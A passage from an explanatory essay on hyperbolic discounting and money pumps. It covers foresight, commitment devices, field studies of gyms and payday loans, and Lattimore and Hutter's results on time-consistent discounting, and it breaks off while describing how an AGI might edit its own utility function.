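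An exponential discounter with the weights 1, 0.5 and 0.25 would give the adversary nothing. Callender uses the comparison to argue that a hyperbolic discounter can be so close to an exponential one that no reversal ever matters. The periods might each last decades, or nobody might ever offer a trade that depends on the difference between 0.24 and 0.25. The size of the spread is therefore more informative than the fact that someone could exploit the agent.

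### What the first contract adds

The second contract is just a very expensive loan. The adversary lends $50 on Friday and collects $105 on Saturday, earning $55. If it adds the first contract at the original price, it takes in another $55 and pays out $100, so its total profit falls to $10. Even at the best possible prices, the first contract costs the adversary a cent.

In return, the adversary gets security, because the first contract hedges the loan. With the loan alone, it has to put up $50 of its own money and hope that the agent repays $105 the next day. With both contracts, it collects $55 on Friday before lending the $50, and on Saturday it owes the agent $100 and is owed $105. If the agent refuses to pay on Saturday, the adversary can keep the $100 and is only $5 short of what it was owed.

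Every self regrets the result when the agent signs both contracts. If the agent signs only the second, it has $50 more to spend on Friday, so it hasn't suffered a sure loss. Friday's self is glad to have signed and the earlier self objects, as in the choice between 16 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday, where one self also gains at another's expense.

For most real agents, the loan is the bigger danger. The LessWrong post *Does Hyperbolic Discounting Really Exist?* asks why hyperbolic discounting leads to so little money-pumping if it is so common, and remarks that even the dieting and gambling industries are fairly small. Perhaps a lender who finds a customer willing to pay $105 tomorrow for $50 today has little reason to set up the rest of the pump. The scarcity of complete money pumps is therefore weak evidence that people discount exponentially.

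Ahmed suggests that annual gym memberships might be a real-world example of this exploitation. Many people buy one and then hardly use it. The earlier self pays for exercise, the later self gives it up for a quiet evening, and the gym keeps the fee. Ahmed adds that DellaVigna and Malmendier, the economists who documented this in 2006, suggest overconfidence as another explanation. A member who misjudged how often they would go hasn't necessarily changed their preferences.

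### What the adversary needs

The adversary has to know the agent's discount function well enough to set both prices. An agent that gave later days a weight of 0.5 would sign the first contract but refuse the second, because it would count the $105 as $52.50. The adversary would then have paid $100 for $55. It can reduce this risk by charging almost $100 in the first contract, so that it would lose very little if the agent refused the second. But it still has to predict that the agent will change its mind, and roughly at what price.

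It is hard to find out whether people's preferences actually reverse, because experimenters usually ask people at a single sitting about waits that start now and waits that start later. Callender points out that people who refuse the first kind and accept the second haven't changed their minds yet. An agent that becomes more patient with age might give the same answers and never reverse a preference. Ahmed agrees that nobody could exploit an agent whose patience grew at exactly the right rate, but sees no reason why the length of someone's past should affect how much they care about their future.

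Callender cites a study by Janssens and colleagues (2017), who questioned people in rural Nigeria twice. Of these, 43.4% changed their minds about the same rewards on the same dates, but only about half of them had also shown the usual pattern in a single sitting. Some of the others were short of cash after an unexpected fall in income. An adversary couldn't have predicted their changes of mind from a discount function, and would have lost money trying.

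The adversary can't get this information from financial markets either. Kocherlakota (2001), in *Looking for Evidence of Time-Inconsistent Preferences in Asset Market Data*, argues that the prices of resellable assets cannot be used to tell whether their owners' preferences are time-inconsistent. Traders would close any gap between the price of holding an asset to the end and the price of buying it now and reselling it.

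The adversary also needs contracts that someone will enforce. By Friday, the first contract requires the later self to pay $55 for something it values at $45. If the later self could cancel the earlier self's contract without penalty, it would, and the adversary would have nothing to combine with the loan.

Finally, the agent must have no better offer. Most real agents do have one, which is the most serious practical objection to the exploit.

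### Access to credit

Miller and Yampolskiy's point about borrowing and lending applies here. Suppose the agent can borrow or deposit money at a bank at 0.1% a day. On Friday, the later self badly wants cash, and the adversary offers it $50 in exchange for $105 on Saturday. The bank will lend it $50 in exchange for $50.05 on Saturday, so the later self should borrow from the bank, however impatient it is.

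The adversary then loses heavily on the first contract. The agent signs it, and on Friday borrows $99.90 from the bank against the $100 it will receive on Saturday. After paying the adversary $55, it has $44.90 left to spend, and on Saturday it repays the bank with the $100. The later self would have lost 10 from this contract without the bank, but is now delighted with it. The agent is as impatient as before and still spends everything on Friday, but the price at which it will trade Saturday money no longer depends on its impatience. It won't sell $100 of Saturday money for less than $99.90 or buy it for more than that, so the adversary has no spread to collect.

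Real agents usually pay more to borrow than they earn on savings, and a larger gap weakens the protection. Suppose the example agent earns nothing on its savings and can borrow only at 10% a day. The later self can get $90.91 from its usual lender by promising $100 on Saturday, so the adversary has to offer more than that, which reduces the largest spread from almost $55 to about $9. An agent with no other lender has no protection.

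Competition between adversaries would have the same effect. If one pays $50 for $105 of Saturday money, a rival can offer $60 and still make a large profit, and a third can offer $70. *Safety in Markets* (Laibson and Yariv, 2007) proves a general version of this for consumers whose preferences over time may take almost any form, and who may believe anything about their own future behaviour. In competitive equilibrium, none of these consumers takes part in a series of trades that strictly reduces what they started with, although a monopolist could exploit them.

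The theorem rules out sure losses, but it doesn't imply that such consumers do well. Laibson and Yariv find that unusual preferences still lead to different outcomes from standard ones, so a present-biased consumer could save far too little by the standards of an earlier self. The theorem also depends on low trading costs. In a 2004 version of the paper, also called *Safety in Markets*, Yariv and Laibson found that when trading is costly, sequences of trades that lose money become plausible, but only for agents who are wrong about their own future behaviour.

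Credit also protects an agent only if the agent thinks to use it. Andreoni, Gravert and colleagues, in *Arbitrage or Narrow Bracketing on Using Money to Measure Intertemporal Preferences*, distinguish two ways in which people in an experiment might treat an offer of money at different dates. They might compare it with market interest rates, so that their choices reveal those rates rather than their own patience, or they might consider it in isolation, so that their choices reveal their own discount rates. An agent that considers each contract in isolation could lose money to the adversary even if it could borrow from a bank.

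The objection doesn't work against Ahmed's version because, as Ahmed notes, nobody can invest well-being for a future return. Alice can't borrow it either. But it is hard to see who would offer her those trades, since an adversary usually can't gain the well-being she loses. Few adversaries would therefore have the means or the motive to attempt the exploit with well-being. It is easier to carry out with money, but credit can then block it.

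### What a sure loss proves

Callender describes how exploitation became the main argument for exponential discounting. After Strotz's theorem, economists could argue that other discount functions cause preference reversals that someone could exploit, and that exploitable preferences are irrational. Callender disputes the last step and calls the link between exploitation and irrationality "very tenuous".

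One of Callender's reasons is that a possible loss isn't an actual one. The agent is at risk only from someone who knows that it will change its mind and at what prices. People rarely meet anyone like that, so it might be rational to assume that they won't. This is a fair defence of someone who deals mostly with strangers, but a poor one of someone who borrows every week from the same lender, who records every offer they accept.

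Callender also draws on an older debate about degrees of belief. Someone whose beliefs break the rules of probability will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money, known as a Dutch book, and many philosophers take this to show that the beliefs are irrational. Others reply that such beliefs will also lead someone to accept a set of bets that is certain to make money. A benefactor can similarly guarantee the example agent a gain by charging its earlier self $50 for $100 of Saturday money and then paying its later self $60 for it. The agent signs both contracts and gains $10. An agent that weighted the two days equally would sign only the first contract and gain $50, so the example agent's preferences still leave it worse off by its earlier self's standards.

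Another argument is that people change, and reason doesn't require them to keep wanting what they once wanted. Callender imagines someone who buys a bright orange car because they would have preferred it ten years ago, and finds this more strange than rational. The argument seems right when a person's tastes have changed or they have learned something. It is less convincing for the example agent, which has learned nothing between Thursday and Friday and still likes money just as much.

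Ahmed takes exploitation more seriously, though cautiously. On this view, a sure loss is a reason to call Alice's preferences irrational, and it shows at least that they are inefficient, because she cheats herself out of future well-being that she cares about.

The two sides in the LessWrong discussion disagreed about whether she cheats *herself*. If the selves are separate agents, the loss is like the prison terms that Tanya and Cinque both serve when both confess. That outcome is also inefficient, but this doesn't mean either prisoner reasoned badly. The defender thought that demanding that all of a person's selves do well together was at least as arbitrary as demanding it of everyone within a state's borders.

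The critic points out that deciding takes time, so you couldn't make decisions if all your other selves disappeared, though you still could if everyone else in the country did. This is a good reason not to treat selves exactly like strangers, but it doesn't show how much weight an earlier self must give to each later day. An agent could depend on its later selves in order to think and still give them a weight of 0.45.

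The critic also argued by comparison with intransitive preferences. Suppose an agent prefers paper to rock, scissors to paper and rock to scissors, and will pay a cent for each improvement. If it starts with rock and makes three swaps, it has rock again but is three cents poorer. The critic pointed out that here, too, one could say a different self made each swap.

The defender's answer, that someone can exploit intransitive preferences in a single step, suggests separating the two cases by offering one self all the trades at once and letting it judge each separately. The intransitive agent accepts every swap, because a single self holds all three preferences. The example agent never accepts both contracts. On Thursday it would sign the first and reject the second, which it values at −24.75. On Friday it would sign the second and, if free to choose, reject the first, which it values at −10.

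The intransitive agent's preferences conflict with each other at a single moment, while the example agent's preferences conflict only with those it has on other days. This difference supports the defender's claim that none of the example agent's selves is irrational taken alone, but it doesn't make the example agent any safer. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, construct a pump that works on agents with intransitive preferences even if they see the offers coming.

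Ahmed's main target is an argument from Derek Parfit that would help the defender. Parfit held that it can be rational to care less about your distant future because fewer psychological connections, such as memories and character traits, link you to the person you will be then. If so, a later self is a little like somebody else, and discounting its interests needs no further justification.

Ahmed shows that this reasoning usually leads to exploitable preferences. Suppose that half of a person's connections are memories, which fade at 50% a day, and the other half are character traits, which fade at 20% a day. (These rates are unrealistically fast, but only the difference between them matters.) Because the memories fade faster, traits make up more of what remains, and the total falls by a smaller percentage each day. A day's delay starting tomorrow multiplies the value of a benefit by 0.68,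 and one starting the day after multiplies it by 0.72. An adversary can exploit that difference. Ahmed concludes that Parfit's argument justifies only a form of discounting that is arguably irrational.

A defender could accept the calculation and reject the conclusion, since separate people with good reasons for their preferences can still end up in a prisoner's dilemma. But the defender can't deny that the loss matters to both selves. Once the agent has signed both contracts, Friday's self would pay up to $7.25 to cancel them. If the earlier self knew on Thursday that the agent would sign both, it would promise up to $10 of Friday's money to prevent that.

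## How far foresight and commitment protect the agent

An agent that can predict both of its signatures seems able to protect itself easily by refusing the trades. Whether it will refuse depends on how the adversary makes its offers.

### When foresight is enough

In 2008 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky described a simpler money pump as part of an argument against discounting. An agent pays a dollar in 2008 to make sure it gets option A in 2011 instead of option B in 2010. In 2009 it pays another dollar to get B after all, so it has spent two dollars to end up with the option it started with.

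A naive version of the example agent would fall for this. Suppose it is due to receive 16 on Tuesday. On Monday, a seller offers, for a fee of 1, to replace this with 30 on Wednesday. On Tuesday, the seller offers to reverse the switch for another 1. Monday's self values the switch at 0.45 × (30 − 16) = 6.3, so it pays. On Tuesday, the 30 is worth only 13.5 to the agent, so Tuesday's self pays to get the 16 back.

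Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, replied that the 2008 self wouldn't pay. The 2009 self moves later and would reverse the choice, so the first dollar would buy nothing. This is backward induction, which means working out the last choice first and using the answer to work out the choice before it. (He added that a less conventional theory might give the earlier self some bargaining power, but he didn't expect both selves to pay under that theory either.)

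Monday's self can reason in the same way. If it pays, Tuesday's self will switch back, and the agent will get the 16 it would have had anyway. The two fees would cost Monday's self 1 + 0.45 = 1.45, so it keeps its money. Tuesday's self then has nothing to reverse, and the seller earns nothing.

Foresight works here because the two selves are not in a prisoner's dilemma. Monday's self gains 5.3 by paying if Tuesday's self leaves the switch alone, and loses 1.45 otherwise. Paying is therefore not a dominant strategy, and Monday's self can use a correct prediction of what Tuesday's self will do to decide whether to pay.

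The agent has to predict the seller's behavior as well as its own. Suppose Monday's self knows exactly how its preferences will change but isn't sure that the seller will come back on Tuesday. Monday's self will pay the first fee if it thinks the chance of a second offer is below about 79%. A seller who convincingly pretends to have left town can therefore still collect both fees from a sophisticated agent.

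### When foresight makes no difference

The two contracts over Friday and Saturday are harder to escape. Backward induction starts with Friday's self, which gains 2.75 by signing the second contract (the loan) whether or not the agent has signed the first. Thursday's self can predict this. Its best choice depends on whether signing the first contract affects the adversary's next offer.

| Payoff to the earlier self | Adversary offers the loan to anyone | Adversary offers the loan only to signers |
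|---|---|---|
| Signs the first contract | −4.5 | −4.5 |
| Refuses the first contract | −24.75 | 0 |

If the adversary will offer the loan whatever happens, the earlier self can't prevent the loss of 24.75. It can still gain 20.25 from the first contract, so it signs. A naive agent signs for the same gain. The naive agent expects to end up 20.25 better off, while the sophisticated agent expects to end up 4.5 worse off, but both lose $5 on each day.

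If the adversary offers the loan only to an agent that has signed the first contract, refusing that contract prevents both trades. The earlier self then compares 0 with −4.5 and refuses. A naive agent still signs, because it doesn't expect its later self to want the loan.

So the critic in the LessWrong discussion was right that an agent could foresee the whole sequence and sign anyway, provided that the loan doesn't depend on the first contract. Even if the earlier self knows that signing will bring the loan offer and thinks refusing might prevent it, it will still sign if it thinks the adversary is more than about 18% likely to offer the loan after a refusal.

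An adversary often has a good reason to offer the loan even if the agent refuses the first contract, since the loan earns the adversary more without that contract. But an adversary who doesn't trust the agent to repay won't lend without the first contract as security. The loan is then conditional on the first contract, even if the adversary doesn't state this, and a sophisticated agent can avoid the pump by refusing to sign. The exploit therefore works best against a sophisticated agent that lenders trust.

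### Naive and sophisticated agents

Outside the pump, foresight can change what an agent does for better or worse. *Sophisticated present bias*, a chapter of an online text on behavioural economics, gives the example of a library fine that the borrower can settle for $10 today, $15 next week or $25 the week after. The chapter uses a weight of 0.5 for the future, but the example agent's weight of 0.45 leads to the same choices.

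- The naive agent counts the three payments as 10, 6.75 and 11.25, so it plans to pay next week. Next week it compares 15 with 11.25 and waits again. It pays $25.
- The sophisticated agent knows that next week's self will wait. Its real choice is between $10 now and $25 later, which it counts as 11.25. It pays the $10.

In the report-writing example, where writing on a Saturday meant missing that day's film, correct expectations led the agent to finish two weeks early. But foresight can also do harm. *Doing It Now or Later*, by O'Donoghue and Rabin, describes a second case with the same four films, worth 3, 5, 8 and 13, where you have a coupon for one and no money for the others. The next table shows the example agent's reasoning.

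| Week | Value of this week's film | Value of waiting, if naive | Value of waiting, if sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5.85 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 5 | 5.85 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 8 | 5.85 | 5.85 |

The naive agent always expects to hold out for the last film, which it values at 0.45 × 13 = 5.85. It waits for two weeks, gives in during the third and sees the film worth 8. The sophisticated agent knows that it would give in during the third week, so in the second week it would see the film worth 5 rather than wait for the one worth 8. This means that waiting in the first week would get it only the film worth 5, so it uses the coupon at once on the worst film, although all its selves would rather see the best one. O'Donoghue and Rabin compare this to how cooperation unravels in a prisoner's dilemma repeated a known number of times.

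A sophisticated agent may act sooner than an agent with no present bias. In another of their examples, you have to write a paper on Friday, Saturday or Sunday and miss that day's sport on television. The sport is worth 3 on Friday, 8 on Saturday and 13 on Sunday. The paper will bring a later reward of 12 if you write it on Friday evening and 18 if you have a whole day for it. Someone who weighted every day equally would choose Saturday, for a net 10. The example agent's Saturday self would put the paper off until Sunday, for a net 5. Friday's self foresees this and writes the paper immediately, for a net 9. A naive agent would end up working on Sunday, so the sophisticated agent does better, though it starts earlier than it would like.

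In their model of a task that someone has to do exactly once, O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that a sophisticated agent never acts later than a naive one with the same preferences. From a long-run view that weights all periods equally, acting sooner never hurts the agent when the costs are immediate and the rewards come later, but it often does when the rewards are immediate. Even then, a sophisticated agent may benefit from giving in early to a small temptation if that avoids a later one that would do great harm.

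Even a small bias can do great harm. Suppose β is 0.9 and an agent can take a reward only once. The reward starts at 10 and grows by 10% a week for 20 weeks, to 67.3. Waiting just one more week never seems worthwhile, since 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99. The sophisticated agent foresees that if it waited, it would take the reward the following week, so it takes the 10 immediately. The naive agent waits until the second-to-last week and gets 61.2. If the same numbers are the costs of a task, the naive agent does worse. It puts the task off every week and ends up with a cost of 67.3, while the sophisticated agent does the task at the start at a cost of 10.

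### An agent that waits forever

With no deadline, a naive agent can do even worse. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, describe an agent that gives full weight to the current step and the next one, and none to anything later. At each step it can either wait or collect a reward and finish. The reward is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on.

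At the first step, the agent prefers a reward of 2/3 at the next step to 1/2 now, so it waits. At the second step, it prefers 3/4 at the next step to 2/3 now, so it waits again. It always intends to collect the reward at the next step, but it never does. An exponential discounter also waits for a while, but it stops once the growth in the reward no longer makes up for the delay.

Lattimore and Hutter then ask what the agent should do if it knows that its preferences are inconsistent. They treat the agent's self at each step as a player in a game and look for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a policy that no single self would want to depart from, given what the others will do. They prove that at least one exists for every discount function and environment that meets their fairly mild conditions.

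In this case there are exactly two equilibria. If the next self will collect, the current self should wait, because the next reward is larger and still within its horizon. If the next self will wait, the current self should collect, because it doesn't care about anything after the next step. So either the odd-numbered selves are willing to collect and the even-numbered ones aren't, or the reverse. The agent gets 1/2 at the first step if the odd-numbered selves are the willing ones, and 2/3 at the second step if the even-numbered selves are.

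The first self prefers the 2/3 and can try to get it by waiting, but this works only if the second self also believes that it is its turn to collect. If the second self expects the third to collect, it waits too. Foresight therefore has to include a shared expectation about which equilibrium the selves are playing. Backward induction can't supply one because there is no last step. Lattimore and Hutter call the question of how players might choose between such equilibria "surprisingly understudied", and count it as a reason to avoid inconsistent discounting.

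They also prove that if an agent's discounting is almost consistent, its first self will lose only a little when later selves change the plan. This is compatible with the large losses from a small β, because their limit on the loss sums the disagreements between each self and the next. A small disagreement that recurs 20 times can still add up to a large loss.

A shorter example from the same paper shows how much foresight helps and what it leaves unsolved. The first self can take a reward of 4 and finish. Otherwise, it gets 1, and the second self chooses between 3 at once and 1 followed by 3. The first self weights the three steps by 2, 1 and 2, while the second self weights the last two by 3 and 1.

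- The first self values the 4 at 8. It values the path on which the second self takes the 3 at once at 5, and the path on which the second self waits for it at 9.
- The second self values taking the 3 at once at 9 and waiting for it at 6, so it will take it.

A naive first self continues, hoping for 9, and ends up with 5, while a sophisticated one takes the 4 and ends up with 8. To get 9, the first self would have to control what the second self does.

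### The price of a commitment

Wei Dai mentioned one way to get this control, a commitment that a third party enforces. Suppose a bank offers on Thursday to lock the example agent's account so it can't take out a loan on Friday. If the later self is going to sign the second contract, the earlier self loses 24.75, so it would pay up to $24.75 on Thursday for the lock, or promise up to $55 of Friday's money. The later self would lose only the 2.75 it would have gained by signing.

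The earlier self values this lock much more highly than a way of cancelling both contracts, for which it would promise only $10 of Friday's money, because the lock leaves it free to sign the first contract. With the lock in place, the earlier self gets 20.25 and the later self gets −10. The agent gives up $55 on Friday and receives $100 on Saturday, so it no longer suffers a sure loss, but the two selves haven't cooperated. The earlier self has defected and prevented the later one from doing the same. Similarly, the runner's Monday self might book a strict trainer for Tuesday and then spend Monday on the sofa. Both selves would get 0 from a commitment that bound them equally, but a self that can bind its successors while leaving itself free will usually prefer to do that.

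The seller of a lock can also exploit the agent. If the agent cannot sign the first contract and pays $24 for protection from the loan, it has $24 less on Thursday and gains nothing on any other day. That is a sure loss by the usual definition, even though the agent paid willingly and the protection worked. A lender could try to collect such a payment by threatening to offer the loan, but at these prices it would earn more by lending.

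A dishonest seller could sell the lock on Thursday for $24 and the key on Friday for $2. The later self would pay for the key because opening the lock is worth 2.75 to it. This is Yudkowsky's pump again, with the lock in place of option A. A sophisticated agent would refuse to buy a lock from anyone who might sell the key. An honest seller therefore has to show that it won't sell the key, which may be difficult if selling keys is profitable.

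Many commitments attach a penalty to an option instead of removing it, so the agent has to choose the right penalty. The runner's Tuesday self gains 1.5 by skipping a session, so a penalty of 1.6, payable on Tuesday, is enough to make it train. Suppose Monday's self knows that it is present-biased but thinks its β is 0.55 when it is actually 0.45. It expects Tuesday's self to gain only 0.5 by skipping, so it agrees to a penalty of 1. The commitment fails, because Tuesday's self still gains by skipping and paying the penalty. A fully naive agent would have seen no need for the contract, and a fully sophisticated one would have chosen a larger penalty.

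Even a perfect lock has a drawback, because the later self may have a good reason to want the money. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an emergency on Friday in which $50 at once would do $200 worth of good by both selves' standards. In an emergency, the loan would be worth 0.45 × (200 − 105) = 42.75 to the earlier self. The 10% chance of losing this benefit reduces the value of the lock from 24.75 to 18. If the chance of an emergency is above about 37%, the earlier self wouldn't accept the lock even for free.

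### Whether people buy commitments

An agent with consistent preferences has no use for commitment. O'Donoghue and Rabin note that a naive agent has no use for it either, since it never worries that tomorrow's self might choose something it dislikes today. Economists therefore look for people who buy commitments, because doing so is evidence of both time inconsistency and some awareness of it.

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, tested this with a bank in the Philippines. They surveyed 1,777 current and former clients, and a month later offered a randomly chosen 710 of them an account that restricted access to their savings; 202 (28.4%) opened one. The survey had included hypothetical questions about waiting for money. Women whose answers showed more patience about waits starting in the future than about waits starting immediately were more likely to open the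 account, as the theory predicts.

A job offers a cleaner test because the experimenter can design a commitment that can only lower the worker's pay. *Temptation and Self Control*, a set of lecture slides (Dean, 2022), describes an eight-month experiment by Kaur and colleagues with 102 data-entry workers in Mysore, India. The workers earned a fixed rate for each piece of work, and in some weeks they could set themselves a daily target. They received half pay if they missed the target and only the normal rate if they met it. A worker with consistent preferences would gain nothing by setting a target above zero, but the workers chose one 36% of the time on days when they came to work.

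The option of setting a target raised output by 120 entries a day, only about 2% of the base of roughly 5,300. The workers who chose targets most often also had the largest rise in output as payday approached, which suggests that they wanted targets because of present bias. They don't match the example agent exactly, because their output rose gradually before payday, while an agent that weighted all later days equally would show a sudden jump on the day itself.

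Dean's slides list take-up rates for commitment contracts from more than 30 studies. The rates range from 11% to 73% for contracts with a penalty and from under 10% to 93% for contracts that remove an option. Researchers made most of these offers. Dean finds arguably little demand for formal commitment outside experiments. Stickk, one website that sells it, has recorded 424,000 commitments in total.

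People who reject commitment may be naive, or they may value flexibility. In an experiment by Dean and McNeill, 124 people chose between pay schemes for doing sums. One scheme rewarded a small number of sums, another rewarded only a large number, and a flexible one offered both. About 35% preferred to keep their options open, while only 6% preferred to restrict them. Those who preferred flexibility tended to use it. Low demand for commitment is therefore weak evidence that people's past and future selves agree, since the example agent would also refuse a lock if it thought an emergency was likely enough.

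People who do accept a commitment may choose badly. John (2015), in *When Commitment Fails*, ran another experiment with low-income savers in the Philippines. They could open an account that required regular instalments and choose the size of the penalty for missing them. On average, offering this account raised bank savings roughly three times as much as offering one that only restricted withdrawals. But 55% of the clients who took it defaulted and paid the penalty.

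John's explanation is that people with imperfect knowledge of their own preferences fail to foresee how they will behave under the contract. The runner who thinks that β is 0.55 makes this mistake. A default doesn't by itself prove that the saver misjudged their self-control, since an unexpected loss of income could also make someone miss an instalment. Still, although savings rose on average, the majority paid for a commitment they didn't keep.

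### Gyms and lenders

A business can make money from customers who overestimate what their later selves will do, even if it doesn't describe anything it sells as a commitment. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, DellaVigna and Malmendier followed 7,752 members of three New England health clubs for about three years, using billing records and the cards members handed in at each visit.

Members who paid a flat monthly fee of over $70 went to the club 4.3 times a month on average, paying more than $17 a visit. They could have bought a ten-visit pass for $100. Of the monthly members, 80% would have spent less if they had paid separately for each visit. Over a whole membership, the average unsubsidised member paid the club roughly $1,400, about $600 more than the same visits would have cost if paid for separately.

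A sophisticated member might choose the monthly contract deliberately. Once they have paid the fee, another visit costs nothing, so Tuesday's self has one less reason to stay at home. The extra $7 or so a visit would then be the price of the commitment. But this explanation doesn't fit the rest of the data. Members who were asked to predict their attendance expected 9.5 visits a month, while actual attendance was 4.17. Those who stopped going let an average of 2.31 full months pass before they cancelled. And although the monthly contract cost more because it allowed cancellation at any time, its members were 17% more likely than annual members to stay beyond a year. (The annual contract ended by itself unless the member renewed it.)

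DellaVigna and Malmendier think overconfidence is the simplest explanation, but gym members could be overconfident about their future self-control or about how efficiently they will organise their lives. Only overconfidence about self-control involves a conflict between selves. Pressure from sales staff could also explain most of the findings, though not the mistaken forecasts. The study therefore gives strong evidence that members pay for visits they don't make, but weaker evidence that present bias is the reason.

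Competition didn't prevent this. The United States had 16,983 health clubs in 2001, and ownership was less concentrated than in most industries. Laibson and Yariv's theorem about competition depends on low trading costs, so it doesn't apply well to gyms. A member can't resell unused visits, and cancelling takes a trip or a letter.

Loans can have the same structure. In 2010 the economists Paul Heidhues and Botond Kőszegi modelled a competitive credit market in which borrowers underestimate their present bias. Lenders in the model offer cheap terms to anyone who repays on schedule, but charge a large penalty for putting off even a small part of the repayment. Borrowers sign because they expect to repay on time, then delay and pay the penalty.

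Suppose a lender gives the example agent $110 on Thursday and asks for either $100 on Friday or $210 on Saturday. On Thursday the agent weights both days equally, so if it is naive, it expects to repay $100 and make a profit. On Friday the $100 counts in full and the $210 counts as only $94.50, so the agent delays and repays $210, which earns the lender $100. A sophisticated agent would know from the start that it was going to repay $210.

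A rival lender could offer $150 on the same terms, and another $200. If competition eliminated all profit, the agent would borrow $210 and repay $210. It would no longer suffer a sure loss, which agrees with Laibson and Yariv's theorem. But it would have borrowed more than twice what it expected to repay. Heidhues and Kőszegi likewise find that their borrowers take on too much debt and suffer large losses in well-being, even though competition removes the lenders' profits. They conclude that banning large penalties for small delays can make borrowers better off.

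This mechanism depends on naive borrowers, but real borrowers may know themselves better than the model assumes. In an experiment published in 2022, Hunt Allcott and three co-authors asked customers of a large payday lender how likely they were to take out another loan, then compared the answers with what happened. (A payday loan is a small, expensive loan due on the borrower's next payday, and many people then borrow again.) The least experienced quarter of borrowers underestimated their chance of borrowing again, but the other three quarters were right on average. Experts the researchers had surveyed beforehand expected borrowers to be much more optimistic about avoiding another loan.

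The borrowers were also willing to pay a significant premium for a reward they would receive only if they stayed out of debt, which suggests that they wanted help controlling their later selves. Experienced borrowers are therefore much like the sophisticated agent facing an unconditional loan offer, since they can predict that they will accept the loan but still accept it. In the researchers' model, banning payday loans leaves borrowers worse off, while limiting repeat borrowing might help by making them repay sooner, as their earlier selves would like.

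## Repair by changing the utility function

An exponential discounter won't sign both contracts over Friday and Saturday, whatever its δ. It signs the first (pay $55 on Friday, receive $100 on Saturday) only if 100δ is more than 55, and the loan (receive $50 on Friday, repay $105 on Saturday) only if 105δ is less than 50.

| Daily factor δ | First contract | Loan |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.55 | Signs | Refuses |
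| Between about 0.476 and 0.55 | Refuses | Refuses |
| Below about 0.476 | Refuses | Signs |

Offering the first contract earlier makes no difference, because the extra delay shrinks both payments by the same factor. Changing the prices doesn't help the adversary either. The agent signs the first contract if it values a Saturday dollar at more than the adversary charges for one, and it signs the loan if it values a Saturday dollar at less than the adversary pays for one. With a constant δ, it signs both only if the adversary pays more than it charges, in which case the adversary loses money.

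The same is true of longer sequences of trades. All the selves of an exponential discounter rank dated payments in the same way, so if each trade is an improvement by that ranking, the whole sequence is too. A sure loss can't be an improvement for an agent that cares about the days involved. (This assumes that the selves also agree about what each trade will bring.)

Exponential discounting alone doesn't protect the agent from the loan. With δ = 0.45, an agent is as impatient between today and tomorrow as the example agent, so it pays $55 for one night's credit, and all its selves approve. It also cares far less about the distant future: the weight on a reward ten days away falls from 0.45 to about 0.0003, and the runner would happily skip both training sessions. With δ = 1, the agent refuses the loan and trains for the race, but it no longer prefers 16 today to 30 tomorrow. Either change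 takes away something that today's self cares about.

### Which preferences are consistent

Other consistent preferences are possible if different selves can discount the same delay differently. Lattimore and Hutter let each self have its own weights for future dates, so an agent could become more patient with age. They prove that an agent's preferences are consistent in every environment if and only if each later self's weights for the remaining dates are proportional to the first self's weights for those dates.

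One half of the proof is easy. Multiplying every weight by the same constant multiplies the value of every plan by that constant, so the best plan stays the best.

Conversely, consistent selves must weight every pair of dates in the same ratio, which makes one self's list of weights a multiple of the other's. If two selves have different ratios, some pair of rewards will make them choose differently. For instance, the example agent's Thursday self weights Friday and Saturday at 0.45 each, while its Friday self weights them at 1 and 0.45. If the choice is between 10 on Friday and 15 on Saturday, the Thursday self values the rewards at 4.5 and 6.75 and plans to wait, but the Friday self values them at 10 and 6.75 and takes the 10.

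The exponential case follows if each self restarts the same schedule D(0), D(1), D(2) and so on. Today's self gives tomorrow a weight of D(1) and the next day D(2). When tomorrow comes, the agent gives those two days D(0) and D(1). If the new list is the old one multiplied by a constant α, then

D(0) = αD(1), D(1) = αD(2), D(2) = αD(3), …

Since D(0) = 1, we get D(1) = 1/α, D(2) = 1/α² and, in general, D(t) = (1/α)ᵗ. This is exponential discounting with δ = 1/α, and it reproduces Strotz's result for an agent that acts in separate steps.

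A designer has many more options if the agent doesn't restart its schedule, because every self can then use any fixed list of weights for particular dates. For example, the agent that waited forever cared only about the current step and the next one, a window that moved forward with it. If it instead cared equally about steps 1 to 10 and not at all about later ones, it would wait until step 10 and collect a reward of 10/11. Lattimore and Hutter point out that this requires the designer to know the agent's lifetime in advance.

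### Preferences that are nearly consistent

A repair may be slightly inaccurate, perhaps because a computer rounds the weights. Lattimore and Hutter's result about almost consistent discounting bounds the harm. They measure the first self's regret, which is how much value it loses by its own weights because each later self follows the plan that looks best at the time instead of the first self's plan.

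The limit depends on how far apart the selves' weights are. Write G(j,k) for the gap between selves j and k, where k is the later one. To find it, take the difference between their weights for each date from k onwards, ignore the signs, and add the differences up. If every reward is between 0 and 1, then

regret ≤ ε + G(1,t) + [G(1,2) + G(2,3) + … + G(t−1,t)].

Here t is the first step at which the rest of the first self's plan is worth at most ε to the first self. If ε = 0, t is the step after the last reward.

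For a present-biased agent with δ = 1, two selves disagree only about the later self's own day, which the earlier self weights at β and the later self at 1. Every gap is therefore 1 − β, and the limit is t(1 − β) times the largest reward. In the example where the reward grew by 10% a week for 20 weeks, from 10 to 67.3, the agent has 21 chances to collect it, so t is 22. If β is 0.999, the regret can't be more than about 1.5. If β is 0.9, the limit is about 148, which is useless because the agent could never lose more than 67.3. The result therefore gives a useful limit for rounding errors but not for mild present bias.

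A much tighter general limit isn't possible. Lattimore and Hutter construct a case in which each self ignores its own step and gives every later step, up to a deadline, the same tiny weight. The agent can start a steady income at any step, and the payments are very slightly larger the later it starts. Each self prefers to start at the next step, because waiting loses only the current payment, which that self ignores. The agent therefore keeps waiting and ends up with a single payment instead of one at almost every step, even though any two selves' weights differ by only a tiny amount.

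Such cases may be uncommon. Game-playing programs that look a fixed number of moves ahead also have inconsistent preferences, but Lattimore and Hutter think this rarely causes serious trouble, presumably because most games don't reward delay in this way.

### Freezing today's weights

The theorem about consistent lists suggests a repair that takes nothing away from today's self, which is to make every later self use today's list. Miller and Yampolskiy describe how an artificial general intelligence (AGI) could do this by editing its own utility function. The agent starts with the hyperbolic weight 1/(1+t) on satisfaction t days away. It replaces this with

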